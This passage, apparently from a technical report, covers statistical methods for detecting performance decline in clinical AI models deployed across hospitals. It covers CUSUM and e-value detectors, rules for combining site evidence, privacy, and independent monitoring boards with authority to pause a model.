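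For simple counts, this adds little to an ordinary CUSUM, but the guarantee also covers bounded measures with unknown distributions, such as the overlap between two outlines of a tumour, and does not require independent results. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) calls these detectors the first known to have a proven average run length for many such problems. Shin and colleagues demonstrate one on a basketball team's points margins, assuming only that no margin exceeds 80. With a threshold of 1,000 games, more than ten seasons, the detector signalled the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, after a star player returned.

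*Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) describes a method that a network can use without knowing the original error rate. The method calculates one confidence sequence forwards from the first case and another backwards from the latest, and signals a change when the two no longer overlap. It detects larger rises in error with less delay.

Discarding all old data is a poor substitute for restarting, because a moving reference can come to include data from after the change. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) warns that a detector that has kept no earlier evidence may then miss even an abrupt change.

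### Whether a false alarm ever occurs, or how often

The tests in this section offer two kinds of guarantee. Ville's inequality limits the chance that a sound model ever triggers an alarm. A restarting detector will eventually raise a false alarm, but it limits how often this happens. Ramdas (2026) warns in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that the average run length alone can mislead. A method that signals at the first case half the time and at case 2,199 otherwise has an average run length of 1,100, but it would be unusable in practice. E-detectors exclude such behaviour because, with threshold b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t cases is at most t/b. At a threshold of 1,100, the network's chance of a false alarm in the first month is at most 9%.

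Both guarantees can come from almost the same calculation:

M(new) = L × (M(old) + new stake)

If the new stake is always one dollar, the result is the Shiryaev–Roberts detector. Farran instead uses a stake of 1/(n(n + 1)) at case n. These stakes add up to one dollar over an endless stream, so Ville's inequality applies to the bettors' combined wealth. However, later bettors start with very little. The bettor who starts at case 1,200 has less than a millionth of a dollar and has to multiply it by about 29 million to reach 20 dollars.

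The table compares the delays for the network's patients over 80 when their miss rate rises to 0.30, using the same simple division as before.

| Guarantee for a sound model | Delay if the decline starts after 1 year | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| At least 11 months between false alarms on average | 17 days | 17 days |
| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm in the first year | 24 days | 24 days |
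| At most a 5% chance of a false alarm ever | 42 days | 53 days |

The strictest guarantee adds weeks to the detection delay, and the added delay grows slowly with time. Saha and Ramdas (2026) prove a similar result in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*. For changes from one unknown distribution to another, they show that the additional delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the change.

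Farran's method tests whether a model's calibration has changed, and needs no reference period. In 10,000 simulated streams with 2,500 cases before the change and 2,500 after, it detected changes about as often as the best of seven common detectors. It was much slower when the change affected only part of the range of inputs, which is how a decline in one subgroup would appear. The signal also fades as post-change cases accumulate, because the method compares each case with all earlier ones.

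For an open-ended deployment in which an alarm leads to a review, it is usually better to limit how often false alarms occur, because a needless review every few years does less harm than several more weeks of missed patients. Limiting the chance of ever raising a false alarm makes sense when an alarm has consequences that are hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a product from every site. That limit applies only until the first alarm. If the network investigates, finds nothing and starts again with a new 5% limit, it has in effect accepted occasional false alarms. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) notes that the guarantee for a restarting detector likewise covers the first false alarm but does not limit the number after restarts. Each new run has the same guarantee only if its assumptions still hold.

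### Models that adapt while in use

Those assumptions are hardest to satisfy when the model keeps changing. In test-time adaptation, a model adjusts its parameters to each batch of new inputs without seeing the outcomes. This can help when a site starts using a new scanner, but the model can also collapse and give every case the same answer.

*Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extends the running-risk test to such models without using new outcomes. The method treats low confidence as a sign of error and corrects for cases in which the model is uncertain but right. If the model is uncertain about 30% of current cases, and 8% of reference cases were uncertain but correct, then at least about 22% of current answers are probably wrong. This estimate holds only if uncertain but correct answers have not become much more common, or if confident errors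 offset the increase. Checking this condition requires outcomes.

The team used 1,000 labelled reference cases, set a tolerance of 5 percentage points and allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. When severe noise degraded the images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It raised no alarm on unchanged images or on satellite images where the error rose but remained within the tolerance. It also detected a deliberately induced collapse. Confidence was unreliable for methods that adapt only the model's last layer, so the team replaced it with a measure of how far each image lay from the typical examples of each class. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful, and suggest controlling the average run length instead.

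*The Premise Is the Problem* shows how badly a detector can perform when its assumptions fail. It replayed the evidence from 405 runs of a self-monitoring, adapting model on unchanged data through CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts e-detectors. Both raised false alarms in all 405 runs, even at a threshold of 100,000. The detectors assumed that the order of the results carried no information. But each case an adapting model processes can change how it scores the next, so the scores can follow a pattern even when the data have not changed.

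A betting test on confirmed outcomes is safer for a model that adapts. The test's guarantee requires only that the chance of a miss, given everything that has happened so far, stays at or below the acceptable rate. An adapting model can meet that condition, but the hospital still has to wait for the outcomes.

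## Combining the sites' evidence

Sites can run their own charts and tests and send the coordinator only the results, such as a CUSUM total, a p-value or an e-value. Each site can then keep its own reference, but the coordinator needs a rule for combining the results into one decision. The right rule depends on whether the coordinator wants to know if any site has drifted, if the sites have drifted together, or which sites have drifted.

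### One failing site or ten

Suppose the miss rate among patients over 80 rises from 0.10 to 0.30 at only some of the ten hospitals. The table compares one CUSUM chart of counts summed across the network with a separate chart for each hospital. All the charts use a threshold of 7, so both approaches have the same guaranteed 11-month gap between false alarms.

| Hospitals affected | Network miss rate | Delay, summed chart | Delay, an affected hospital's own chart |
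|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.30 | 17 days | 5.6 months |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.6 months | 5.6 months |
| 3 | 0.16 | 5.9 months | 5.6 months |
| 1 | 0.12 | No reliable alarm | 5.6 months |

Hospitals where the model works well dilute the evidence from those where it is failing. If it is failing at only one or two hospitals, the summed chart's average score stays below zero, so the total doesn't climb. A network that keeps only the summed chart could therefore miss a hospital where the model fails for three in ten patients.

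The same conflict arises with e-values. Suppose ten independent sites each report one, and the coordinator raises an alarm if the combined value reaches 20, a threshold that limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%.

| Sites' e-values | Product | Average | Half the product plus half the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 400, nine of 0.5 | 0.78 | 40 | 20.6 |
| Ten of 1.6 | 110 | 1.6 | 56 |

The average is the payoff from splitting one dollar equally among bets at the ten sites. One big win is enough to raise the alarm, however badly the other bets go. The product is the payoff from betting the whole dollar at the first site, then betting the proceeds at the second, and so on. Ten small wins multiply to a large sum, but losing half the money at each of nine sites leaves almost nothing of the 400. A coordinator that needs to detect both patterns can put half a dollar on each strategy, which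 raises the alarm in both cases. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, prove that such mixtures are valid for independent sites.

Methods for combining p-values differ in whether they are better at detecting one extreme result or many moderate ones. The Bonferroni rule multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of sites, capping the result at 1, so it ignores how small the other p-values are. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln(p) over S sites and compares the sum with a chi-squared distribution with 2S degrees of freedom. If one site has a p-value of 0.001 and nine have 0.6, Bonferroni gives 0.01 and Fisher's method gives 0.29. If all ten have 0.2, Bonferroni gives 1 and Fisher's method gives 0.04.

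A large product doesn't prove that all ten sites have drifted, because one e-value of a million multiplied by nine of 0.5 is still about 1,950. The coordinator would need an e-value of at least 20 from each site to establish that every site has drifted. That is rarely worth waiting for if the purpose is to protect patients.

Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, compared six detection methods on 100 simulated data streams, of which 1, 25, 50 or all 100 changed. They kept the total strength of the change constant and set every method to the same false-alarm rate. Methods designed for changes in few streams were fastest when one stream changed. As more streams changed, these methods lost their advantage, and a method that pulls all the streams' estimates towards a common point did better. Their review also describes a simple compromise, which is to add up the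 sites' local CUSUM totals. Each total cannot fall below zero, so a site with no drift cannot offset the evidence of drift at another. This method also doesn't require the sites to start drifting on the same day.

### When the combined evidence is valid

The average of several e-values is also an e-value, because the expected value of an average is the average of the expected values. This holds even if the sites share patients, staff or seasons. Vovk and Wang show that, without assumptions about how the sites are related, essentially no other rule that treats all sites alike can do better.

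The product is valid only if the sites are independent, or at least if each bet remains fair given the results of the earlier ones. If all ten sites always had the same result, a miss would multiply the money by 2¹⁰ in one round of the usual bet. At the acceptable miss rate of 0.10, the product would average about 103 instead of 1. *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) adds that the product has a large variance even when the sites are independent. According to *Merging sequential e-values via martingales* (2020), the difficulty is reversed for p-values, which are easy to combine when independent and hard to combine when dependent.

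When monitoring runs over time, each site's e-value must also stay valid if the coordinator uses data from all the sites to decide when to stop. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, point out that a site's running e-value may be valid only when that decision uses the site's own data alone. Suppose hospital A transfers patients to hospital B, and A's records reveal whether the model will miss B's next case. B's bettor has one dollar, the model misses 10% of cases, and a miss doubles the bettor's money. A coordinator who sees A's records can stop at once if the next case will be a catch, and wait one more case if it will be a miss. The expected amount at stopping is then 0.90 × 1 + 0.10 × 2 = 1.10 dollars, which is more than the one dollar a fair bet allows.

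This cannot happen if the sites' data are independent. Wang and colleagues give a weaker condition that is enough for averages and for the multiple-testing rules below. Outcomes at different sites may depend on each other at any one time, but once the recorded information about the current case is known, earlier results must not help predict a new outcome. Unrecorded transfers between hospitals would break this condition.

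*Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* (2024) proposes shrinking e-values built on different information before combining them. One valid way is to replace each e-value with half the square root of the highest value it has ever reached. This greatly weakens the evidence. The e-value of 400 becomes 10, and if the other nine never rose above their starting value of 1, the average falls from 40 to 1.45. Recording transfers and counting each patient at only one hospital is better.

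### How much each site has to reveal

A hospital may be willing to report whether its own test was significant but not the p-value itself. Dubey and Huo (2026), in *Federated multiple testing with quantized p-values under family-wise error control*, calculate how much power (the chance of detecting a real effect) such coarse reports lose compared with the most powerful procedure that uses every p-value. Their coordinator tests one or more hypotheses, such as a decline in each of several subgroups, and limits the chance of even one false alarm among them, called the family-wise error rate, to 5%.

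In the main example, two sites each have weak evidence. A one-bit report, which states only whether the p-value is below a well-chosen threshold, loses 1.1% of the power for one hypothesis and 8.5% for two. For two hypotheses, a two-bit report, which states which quarter of the range from 0 to 1 contains the p-value, keeps 97.1% of the power, and a three-bit report, which divides the range into eighths, keeps 99.2%. In general, the loss shrinks with the square of the number of possible values. The loss also depends on the number of sites. With ten sites, one-bit reports with the best common threshold lose 18.4% of the power even for a single hypothesis.

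These figures apply when the coordinator knows the distribution of p-values after a decline and tests independent hypotheses jointly. A monitoring network can seldom assume these conditions, because its subgroups overlap and nobody knows the size of the next decline. Dubey and Huo's more robust rule tests each hypothesis separately. With two hypotheses and one-bit reports, it loses 45.8% of the power. Coarse reporting causes little of that loss, since the best separate tests with full p-values lose 45.3%.

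The model also assumes that a decline is present at every site or at none. Reports that sort p-values into eight equal ranges are poor at finding a single failing hospital, because 0.0001 and 0.12 both fall in the lowest range. A network that uses such reports should add a category for extreme results.

### Why unanimity is costly

A coordinator might act only when every site reports a problem. With ten sites and a 5% chance of a false alarm, each site must then report a problem whenever its p-value is below 0.74, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. A report from any one site is therefore very weak evidence of a problem, yet a single site with a p-value of 0.80 can prevent the alarm.

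Suppose five of the ten sites have drifted. The p-values at the five sound sites all fall below 0.74 only 22% of the time, so unanimity detects the problem at most 22% of the time, however badly the model performs at the other five. Suppose the coordinator instead uses a counting rule that raises an alarm when at least three sites have p-values below 0.05. If each drifted site has a 60% chance of such a p-value, this rule detects the problem 74% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of only 1.2%. Even if all sites have drifted, adding sites helps unanimity much less than it helps counting. For a family of such cases, Dubey and Huo show that the chance of missing the drift falls exponentially with the number of sites under the best counting rule, but only polynomially under unanimity.

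One test of the rules used published results from the FeTS brain tumour challenge, covering 2,178 cases from 25 institutions. It compared one model with four others on three tumour regions, which gave 12 claims. Each institution's p-value came from the number of cases in which the first model had the higher Dice score.

| Report from each institution | Claims established, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Whether p is at most 0.803, with all 25 required to agree | 5 |
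| Whether p is in the lower half | 8 |
| Which quarter contains p | 10 |
| Which eighth contains p | 11 |
| The full p-value | 12 |

With the second report, 20 of the 25 institutions in the lower half were enough to establish a claim. The first two reports each use one bit, so the difference between five and eight claims comes from the threshold and the counting rule. An established claim means only that the first model won most cases at one or more institutions. Dubey and Huo also chose the claims after the challenge was over, but they found the same pattern in a psychology project that had fixed its 16 tests in advance. Across 35 samples, counting the results that pointed in the predicted direction established 14 effects, as many as using the full p-values. Requiring unanimity established 11. Neither dataset involved a model that declined over time.

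### Naming the failing sites

The coordinator has to correct for the number of tests, as with control charts. If ten hospitals each monitor five subgroups with two measures, Bonferroni's correction raises the e-value threshold from 20 to 2,000. Detection then takes about 37 more positive cases, or nearly four more months for one hospital's patients over 80. Monitoring fewer subgroups and measures shortens this delay.

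Less strict rules use the evidence better. Suppose two of the ten sites have e-values of 180 and 120, the other eight each have an e-value of 0.5, and the permitted error is 5%.

| Rule | What it limits | Sites named |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of naming any sound site | None |
| e-Holm | Chance of naming any sound site | The site with 180 |
| e-BH | Expected share of sound sites among those named | Both sites |

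Bonferroni requires an e-value of 10 × 20 = 200. The e-Holm procedure names a site if every group of sites that includes it has an average e-value of at least 20. The site with 180 has its lowest group average when grouped with the eight low values, at 184/9, or 20.4. The same grouping gives 13.8 for the site with 120, so e-Holm names only the site with 180. Hartog and Lei (2026) prove in *Family-wise Error Rate Control with E-values* that e-Holm names at least as many sites as converting each e-value to the p-value 1/e and applying Holm's correction. In this example, Holm's correction names none. If the running e-values are valid for someone who sees all the sites' data, e-Holm also limits the chance of ever naming a sound site.

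The e-BH procedure limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It flags the r sites with the largest e-values if the r-th largest is at least 200/r. Here the second-largest e-value is 120, which exceeds 200/2 = 100, so the procedure flags the top two sites. *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes* (2025) shows that the sites may stop their tests at different times if all the e-values are valid under one shared history of information. The 5% limit shrinks in proportion to the share of sites that have not drifted, so it is 3.5% if three of ten have drifted. The false discovery rate suits alarms that lead to a review of records, but the family-wise rate is better when an alarm means suspending the model at a hospital.

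Neither guarantee fits charts that restart their evidence, because such charts eventually raise a false alarm. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, observe that if no site has drifted, every site named at the first alarm is a false discovery, so the false discovery rate at that point is 100%, however long the alarm took. They propose limiting the error divided by the expected length of monitoring, which they call error over patience. For K sites, a maximum monitoring period of H steps and a permitted false discovery rate of q, their rule names the r sites with the largest detector values if the smallest of those r values is at least KH/(qr).

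In the invented network, each site sees 120 positive cases a year. With q = 5%, the threshold is 24,000 if one site has drifted and 2,400 if all ten have. If one hospital's miss rate rises to 0.30, identifying it takes about 81 cases, or eight months. If all ten decline together, identifying them takes about six months because each site must supply its own evidence, although the summed chart raises a general alarm after 17 days. The coordinator should therefore warn all the hospitals without waiting to identify the failing ones.

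In *Sequential Change Point Detection with FDR Control in Reconfigurable Sensor Networks*, Lee, Chen and Li (2025) allow sites to join and leave. Their procedure divides each site's Shiryaev–Roberts value by the time since monitoring began to get an e-value, then applies e-BH. They simulated 100 active sensors over 30 time steps, replaced each sensor after an alarm, and set the permitted false discovery rate at 10%. In the simpler of two simulations, the actual rate never exceeded 1.3%. Of the readings that raised no alarm, 21% came from sensors that had already changed, compared with 35% and 53% for two older methods. The simulated change was three times the standard deviation of the sensors' noise, much larger than a typical monthly change at one hospital.

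This guarantee applies on any date fixed in advance, so it would suit a quarterly report that lists suspect hospitals. But as Dandapanthula and Ramdas note, it does not cover a report issued at the first alarm.

### Private e-values

An e-value can reveal something about individuals, since one additional missed patient doubles it. Differential privacy would normally call for random noise with an average of zero, but adding that to the logarithm of an e-value makes its expected value too high, so the false-alarm guarantee fails. Csillag and Mesquita (2025), in *Differentially Private E-Values*, solve this by shifting the noise downwards:

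private e-value = e-value × e^(−ξ)

Here ξ is normally distributed with mean aΔ²/(4ε) and variance aΔ²/(2ε). Δ is the largest change that one record can make to the logarithm of the e-value, and a smaller ε gives more privacy. The number a is the order of Rényi differential privacy, a variant of standard differential privacy. For the usual bet, Δ is ln 2, or 0.693. With a = 2 and ε = 1, the noise lowers the evidence by an average of 0.24 units per report.

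How much the noise delays detection depends on how often the site reports. One hospital's ten positive cases over 80 supply about 1.25 units of evidence a month after the decline, and with monthly reports about 1.01 of those remain after the noise is added. With weekly reports, the noise would cancel more than 80% of the evidence. At ε = 0.1 the noise removes 2.4 units per report, so with monthly reports the accumulated evidence would on average shrink even while the model was failing. Quarterly reports would still work, but the hospital would typically need three of them, or nine months, to reach 20, compared with about two and a half months without noise. If the network instead adds the noise once, to an e-value computed from the summed counts, the monthly evidence is 12.5 units, far more than the noise removes.

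These calculations assume that each patient appears in only one report. Csillag and Mesquita show that multiplying private e-values from separate patients does not weaken the privacy guarantee, but averaging two from the same patients doubles ε. In their monitoring experiment on public data with a simulated change, the private tests often raised the alarm almost as soon as the non-private test. However, the privacy settings are given as Rényi ε. By the standard conversion, a Rényi ε of 1 with a = 2 guarantees only an ordinary ε of about 12.5, with a one-in-100,000 chance of failure, which is much weaker protection than the limit of 1 a year considered earlier for published counts.

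### Separating lasting differences from change

A funnel plot helps the coordinator judge whether a site's miss rate is unusual for its size. It plots each site's miss rate against its number of positive cases, n, with the limits of a Shewhart chart, three standard errors either side of the network's rate, p₀. The limits narrow as n grows. If p₀ is 10%, they run from 1.8% to 18.2% for a site with 120 positive cases and from 7.4% to 12.6% for a site with 1,200. A ranking of the hospitals would hide this effect of size, as it did for the English hospital trusts. A hospital with an unusually high miss rate may have had it since the model was installed, rather than because of later drift.

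These limits allow only for chance, so at a large site even a harmless lasting difference will fall outside them. A random-effects model also allows for real differences between sites. If their true rates have a standard deviation of τ, the limits become

p₀ ± 3√(p₀(1 − p₀)/n + τ²)

If rates at sites where the model is working properly normally vary with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points (τ = 0.03), the upper limit for the site with 1,200 cases rises from 12.6% to 19.4%, and a rate of 14% there would be within the normal range.

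The coordinator has to estimate τ from the reference period, because a failing site in the current data would raise the estimate and widen its own limits. Among ten sites, no result can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, so a site could never cross a limit of three standard deviations calculated from the same ten results, even if the model missed every case there.

Even with good limits, a plot of current miss rates can't distinguish a hospital that has always been at 16% from one that has risen from 8% to 16%. Plotting each site's change from its own reference separates them, because the first stays near zero and the second rises by 8 points. The first hospital may still fall short of the network's minimum standard.

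A random-effects analysis of these changes estimates their average and how much they differ between sites. The average is the same whether all ten hospitals rise by 5 points or one rises by 50 points and the rest don't change. Cochran's Q can distinguish these cases. To calculate it, the coordinator squares each site's distance from the average change, divides by the chance variance of that site's change, and adds up the results. If every site has changed by the same amount, Q should be about 9, one less than the number of sites. If only one hospital has risen, by 50 points, and each site has 120 positive cases in both the reference year and the current year, Q is well above 100. A high average with a low Q suggests a shared cause, while a high Q means the coordinator should look for the sites responsible. Q often fails to detect real differences when the changes are small or there are few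 cases, so a low value is weak evidence that all sites are alike.

### What the pattern of alarms suggests

The coordinator can see which sites, subgroups and measures raised alarms, and this pattern narrows the search for a cause.

| Pattern | Likely cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many sites, starting at the same time | A vendor update | Model versions; rerun the old version on the same cases |
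| One site, most subgroups | A local change in equipment, coding or staff | That site's data feed and recent changes |
| One subgroup at many sites | A weakness in the model that all sites share | Missed cases in that subgroup at several sites |
| Sites with the same scanner or test kit | An equipment change | Images or test values before and after the change |
| Inputs only, with stable error rates | Harmless data drift, or outcomes still to come | Confirmed outcomes once they arrive |

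A shared weakness may have been harmless until something exposed it, such as a new treatment that made patients over 80 look healthier in their records. Many sites would then raise alarms for that subgroup at once. An update that harmed only older patients would produce the same pattern, and checking the version history is the quickest way to tell the two causes apart.

Alarm dates are a poor guide to whether sites changed at the same time. If the miss rate among patients over 80 rose to 0.30 at all ten hospitals on the same day, chance alone would spread the alarms on the hospitals' individual charts over several months. A hospital with four times as many such patients would typically signal after about six weeks instead of 5.6 months. The coordinator should compare the estimated start of each site's decline, which is the last time its CUSUM total was at zero. The coordinator should also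 examine the charts of sites that have not signalled, because a small hospital may have the same fault but too few cases to trigger an alarm.

A cluster of alarms is unlikely to be due to chance, because false alarms are rare on these charts if their reference rates are correct. A shared cause other than the vendor, such as an epidemic, a new treatment guideline or a change in the hospitals' record system, is more plausible than chance. If the hospitals install an update on different dates, the coordinator can test whether the update caused the decline. If it did, the decline should begin at each hospital after that hospital installed the update, while an epidemic would also affect hospitals still running the old version.

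## Monitoring boards and the authority to stop a model

An alarm protects patients only if someone acts on it, and the people closest to a model may be slow to do so. The company that sells the model wants to keep it running, and the managers who chose it may be reluctant to admit that it has got worse. Clinical trials have a similar conflict of interest, and many deal with it by having an independent committee, called a data and safety monitoring board (DSMB) or data monitoring committee, review the results as they accumulate.

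### How boards work in clinical trials

FDA's *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) dates these boards to at least the early 1960s, when they mainly oversaw large government-sponsored trials at many hospitals. In 1967, advisers to the US National Institutes of Health recommended a formal committee in what became known as the Greenberg Report. Someone had to check the results during a trial to keep participants safe, but the people who designed and ran the trial might not be objective about bad news. The 2006 guidance still applies because its proposed replacement, FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), is still a draft.

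The trial's sponsor, usually a company or public agency, appoints the board. A board of three can be enough. Most boards have doctors from the relevant specialty and at least one statistician, and some add an ethicist or someone with the disease. The FDA advises against appointing anyone who enrols patients in the trial or has a continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor. It also concedes that boards are rarely entirely independent, since the sponsor usually chooses and pays the members.

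A written charter sets out when the board meets, who may see the results and how members declare conflicts of interest. The Clinical Trials Transformation Initiative (CTTI, 2025) recommends that the sponsor and the board agree on the charter before the first patient enrols, so that nobody can adjust the rules to suit the results.

Meetings usually have an open session and a closed session. The sponsor can attend the open session, which covers matters such as recruitment and late data. Only the board and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare results between the treatment groups. The FDA recommends telling the board which group received the treatment, because members who see only "Group A" and "Group B" may be unable to weigh its benefits against its harms. A common precaution is to print the codes in the report and send the key separately.

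Monitoring boards compare groups because single events are often uninformative. In a trial of a diabetes drug, nobody can tell whether the drug caused a particular heart attack, since people with diabetes have more of them anyway. The board therefore checks whether heart attacks are more common in the treated group than in the comparison group. Similarly, a single missed diagnosis may not show that a model has a problem, because even a sound model misses some patients.

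The board's power is advisory. It can recommend that the trial continue, change, pause or stop, and if the harm falls mainly on one subgroup, it can recommend excluding that group. Statistical limits, such as those from alpha spending, guide the board but do not bind it. The FDA usually accepts weaker evidence for stopping a trial because of harm than because of benefit. If the sponsor rejects the board's advice and they cannot resolve the disagreement, CTTI leaves the final decision to the sponsor. The sponsor should then send its reasons and the board's written recommendation to regulators and to the ethics committees that approved the trial, both of which can act on their own judgement.

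### A board for an AI trial in Kenya

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, describe a trial of an AI assistant that had such a board. In 2025, the trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (practitioners with a three-year diploma) to work with or without the assistant at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, all run by the same organisation. A language model read what they entered in the patient's record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which they could ignore.

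The investigators reported every serious adverse event to the board within 48 hours of learning of it. The board reviewed safety after the first 1,000 patients and at other scheduled times, and could recommend changing, suspending or ending the trial. The trial had no formal rule for stopping early because of benefit, since the assistant only advised staff.

The 9,691 patients had 33 serious events: 27 hospital admissions and six deaths. A separate panel of doctors judged that the assistant had caused none of them. In the main analysis, 14 patients in the group with the assistant and 17 in the group without it had a serious event. The board could not have known from the 14 alone whether that number was high. Even with both numbers, the evidence on rare harms was weak, because the confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.30 to 1.94) did not exclude a near-doubling of the odds.

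### What carries over to a deployed model

A monitoring board's independence, access to full results and rules fixed in advance are as useful after a trial as during one. For a network, full results means results by site and subgroup. Trials keep early results secret because staff who knew them might change which patients they recruit. A deployed model has no final result to protect, so each hospital should see its own figures immediately. The names of the other hospitals can still stay confidential, because a hospital that fears publicity may report late or not at all.

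A deployed model usually lacks a randomised control group, so the sites compare its current results with its past ones. In that comparison, a fault in the model can look the same as an epidemic that makes every patient harder to diagnose. The comparison also doesn't show how patients would fare if the hospitals switched the model off. Suppose the invented network's model now misses 30 of every 100 sick patients over 80. Suspending it would prevent ten missed diagnoses a month if clinicians working without it would miss 20, but would add ten if they would miss 40. A control chart can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the model's results have become worse.

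Trials without a control group are the closest precedent. The medical device association AdvaMed has objected that the FDA's draft guidance overlooks trials with historical controls or no control arm (RAPS, *Industry advises practical fixes for new FDA guidance*). Yao, Zhu and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, recommend setting limits for serious side effects in advance even when a trial has no comparison group. One of their methods, Wald's sequential test, uses the event rate expected under standard treatment as the acceptable rate, so the board can judge whether patients would do better on that treatment. A network would similarly need the miss rate of clinicians working without the model, in addition to the model's own past miss rate.

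Trials also have a planned end, while a hospital may use a model for years. A board for a deployed model therefore needs to replace its members periodically and use charts that limit the frequency of false alarms. PRIM&R's *FDA Draft Guidance Explained* notes that some trial boards now oversee a whole development programme instead of a single trial, which is closer to a permanent board.

Finally, the treatment in a trial seldom changes, whereas a vendor can update a hospital's model at any time. The board then has to decide whether the old reference still applies. The Kenyan trial used one release of one language model, and Agweyu and colleagues caution that newer versions may perform differently.

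### Substitutes for a control group

A network can create a temporary control group by introducing a model or an update in stages. If two of the ten hospitals, chosen at random, install an update first, their results can be compared with those of the other eight over the same months. The FDA suggests something similar for short trials, which can pause enrolment while the board reviews the results.

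If the update raised the miss rate among patients over 80 to 0.30, the chart described earlier would need 56 positive cases to detect the rise. Two hospitals would take 2.8 months to collect them, compared with 17 days for all ten. About 11 extra patients would be missed before the alarm in either case. Limiting the update to two hospitals reduces the number missed while waiting for outcomes and decisions, from 20 extra patients a month to four. It also preserves a control group, which is lost once every hospital has the update.

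A hospital can also hide the model's output for a random sample of patients. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* describes a trial at a hospital that already used a commercial product to measure lung damage on CT scans. For about three weeks in 2022, radiologists saw the product's analysis for half of the scans and a notice that AI was unavailable for the other half. The trial shows that a working hospital can do this, but withholding a model may still harm patients once staff rely on it, as Ansari and colleagues argue.

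If hospitals hide a model's output for only a few patients, they need a long time to measure its effect. Suppose clinicians miss 40% of sick patients over 80 without the model and 30% with it. If the ten hospitals hid the output for one patient in ten, the difference would take about ten and a half months to reach two standard errors. Hiding it for half of the patients would shorten this to under four months, but five times as many patients would go without the model's help. In radiology, the doctor can instead record an opinion before seeing the model's answer, so no patient has to go without its help.

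It is easier to compare patients whose doctors used the model with patients whose doctors didn't than to randomise them. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* grouped examinations this way at 12 German sites during routine screening. But doctors may use the model on some kinds of patients more than others, and the board would have to correct for that.

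After an update, the hospitals can keep running the earlier version on the same patients without showing clinicians its results. If the new version misses patients whom the old one flags, the update is the likely cause. If both versions decline, the cause is probably something else, such as a new test kit. The comparison requires the vendor to keep supplying the old version, and it can't show how clinicians would perform without either version.

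### Boards for AI already in use

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes that predefined procedures, such as safety review boards, should guide decisions about deployed systems. Possible actions include retraining a model, narrowing its use and suspending it during an investigation. DiMe, the Digital Medicine Society, proposes an "AI Safety & Performance Board" and a named steward for each model, with three stages of escalation: pause, recalibrate and retire. Board members, such as the hospital's heads of medical information, data, IT and quality, could act quickly but would not be as independent as a trial's board. Feng and colleagues' 2022 paper also calls for hospital units responsible for the quality of AI.

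Some health systems have given people this authority. *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) describes a model for predicting length of stay whose clinical owners could stop its use if it behaved abnormally or raised safety concerns. At Duke Health, staff who report a safety event can mark it as involving AI (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, *AI Safety in Health Systems*, 2026). A clinical reviewer and a member of the AI governance team then join the investigation and pass severe events to the governance leadership as needed. Vanderbilt University's *Human centered design of an artificial intelligence monitoring system* (2025) describes dashboards that help teams across one health system notice and respond to models whose performance is declining.

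Joyce and colleagues recommend that, if possible, the team overseeing a model share no members with the team that deploys it. This applies the principle of a trial board within one organisation. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* adds central oversight across two NHS sites, but only in a simulated clinical setting.

None of these is an independent board that oversees one deployed model at several organisations. The case for such a board is based on the analogy with trials, and there is no direct evidence that it would reduce harm. Evidence for live monitoring of any kind is limited. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review, found that the strongest evidence came from a few studies, mostly in high-income countries and weighted towards radiology.

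### Four designs for the ten hospitals

The table compares four ways to organise monitoring in the invented network when the miss rate among patients over 80 rises from 0.10 to 0.30. The delays come from the earlier section on control charts and don't include the wait for outcomes.

| Design | Time to alarm if all ten hospitals decline | Extra missed patients by then | Time to alarm if one hospital declines | Who decides what to do |
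|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital alone | 5.6 months at an average hospital | 112 | 5.6 months | That hospital |
| Coordinator with network totals | 4.4 months | 88 | No reliable alarm | Each hospital, after a warning |
| Coordinator with counts by site and subgroup | 17 days | 11 | 5.6 months | Each hospital, after a warning |
| The same coordinator with a board | 17 days | 11 | 5.6 months | The board, under an agreed charter |

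The hospitals in the first row chart their patients over 80 separately. One of the ten would probably signal earlier than average by chance, but the other nine might not hear about it. The totals in the second row cover patients of all ages. Separate totals for patients over 80 would shorten the 4.4 months to 17 days, but would still not reliably detect a single failing hospital.

When the model's performance declines at only one hospital, even detailed counts do not speed up detection, because the other nine hospitals have no evidence about a local fault.

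A board's value comes after the alarm, because it doesn't speed up detection either. Suppose the coordinator warns all ten hospitals on day 17, but five of them wait until their own charts confirm the problem. That takes another five months at an average hospital, and in that time the model misses about 50 additional patients across the five. A board can prevent this if the hospitals have already accepted its charter and it meets in time.

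### The cost of waiting for a meeting

Trial boards often meet only a few times a year. The board for the trial described in *TReating Incontinence for Underlying Mental and Physical Health (TRIUMPH)*, for example, meets about twice a year. If the network's board met quarterly and the alarm came just after a meeting, the board would not consider it for another 91 days. With the 17 days needed for detection, the total delay would be 108 days.

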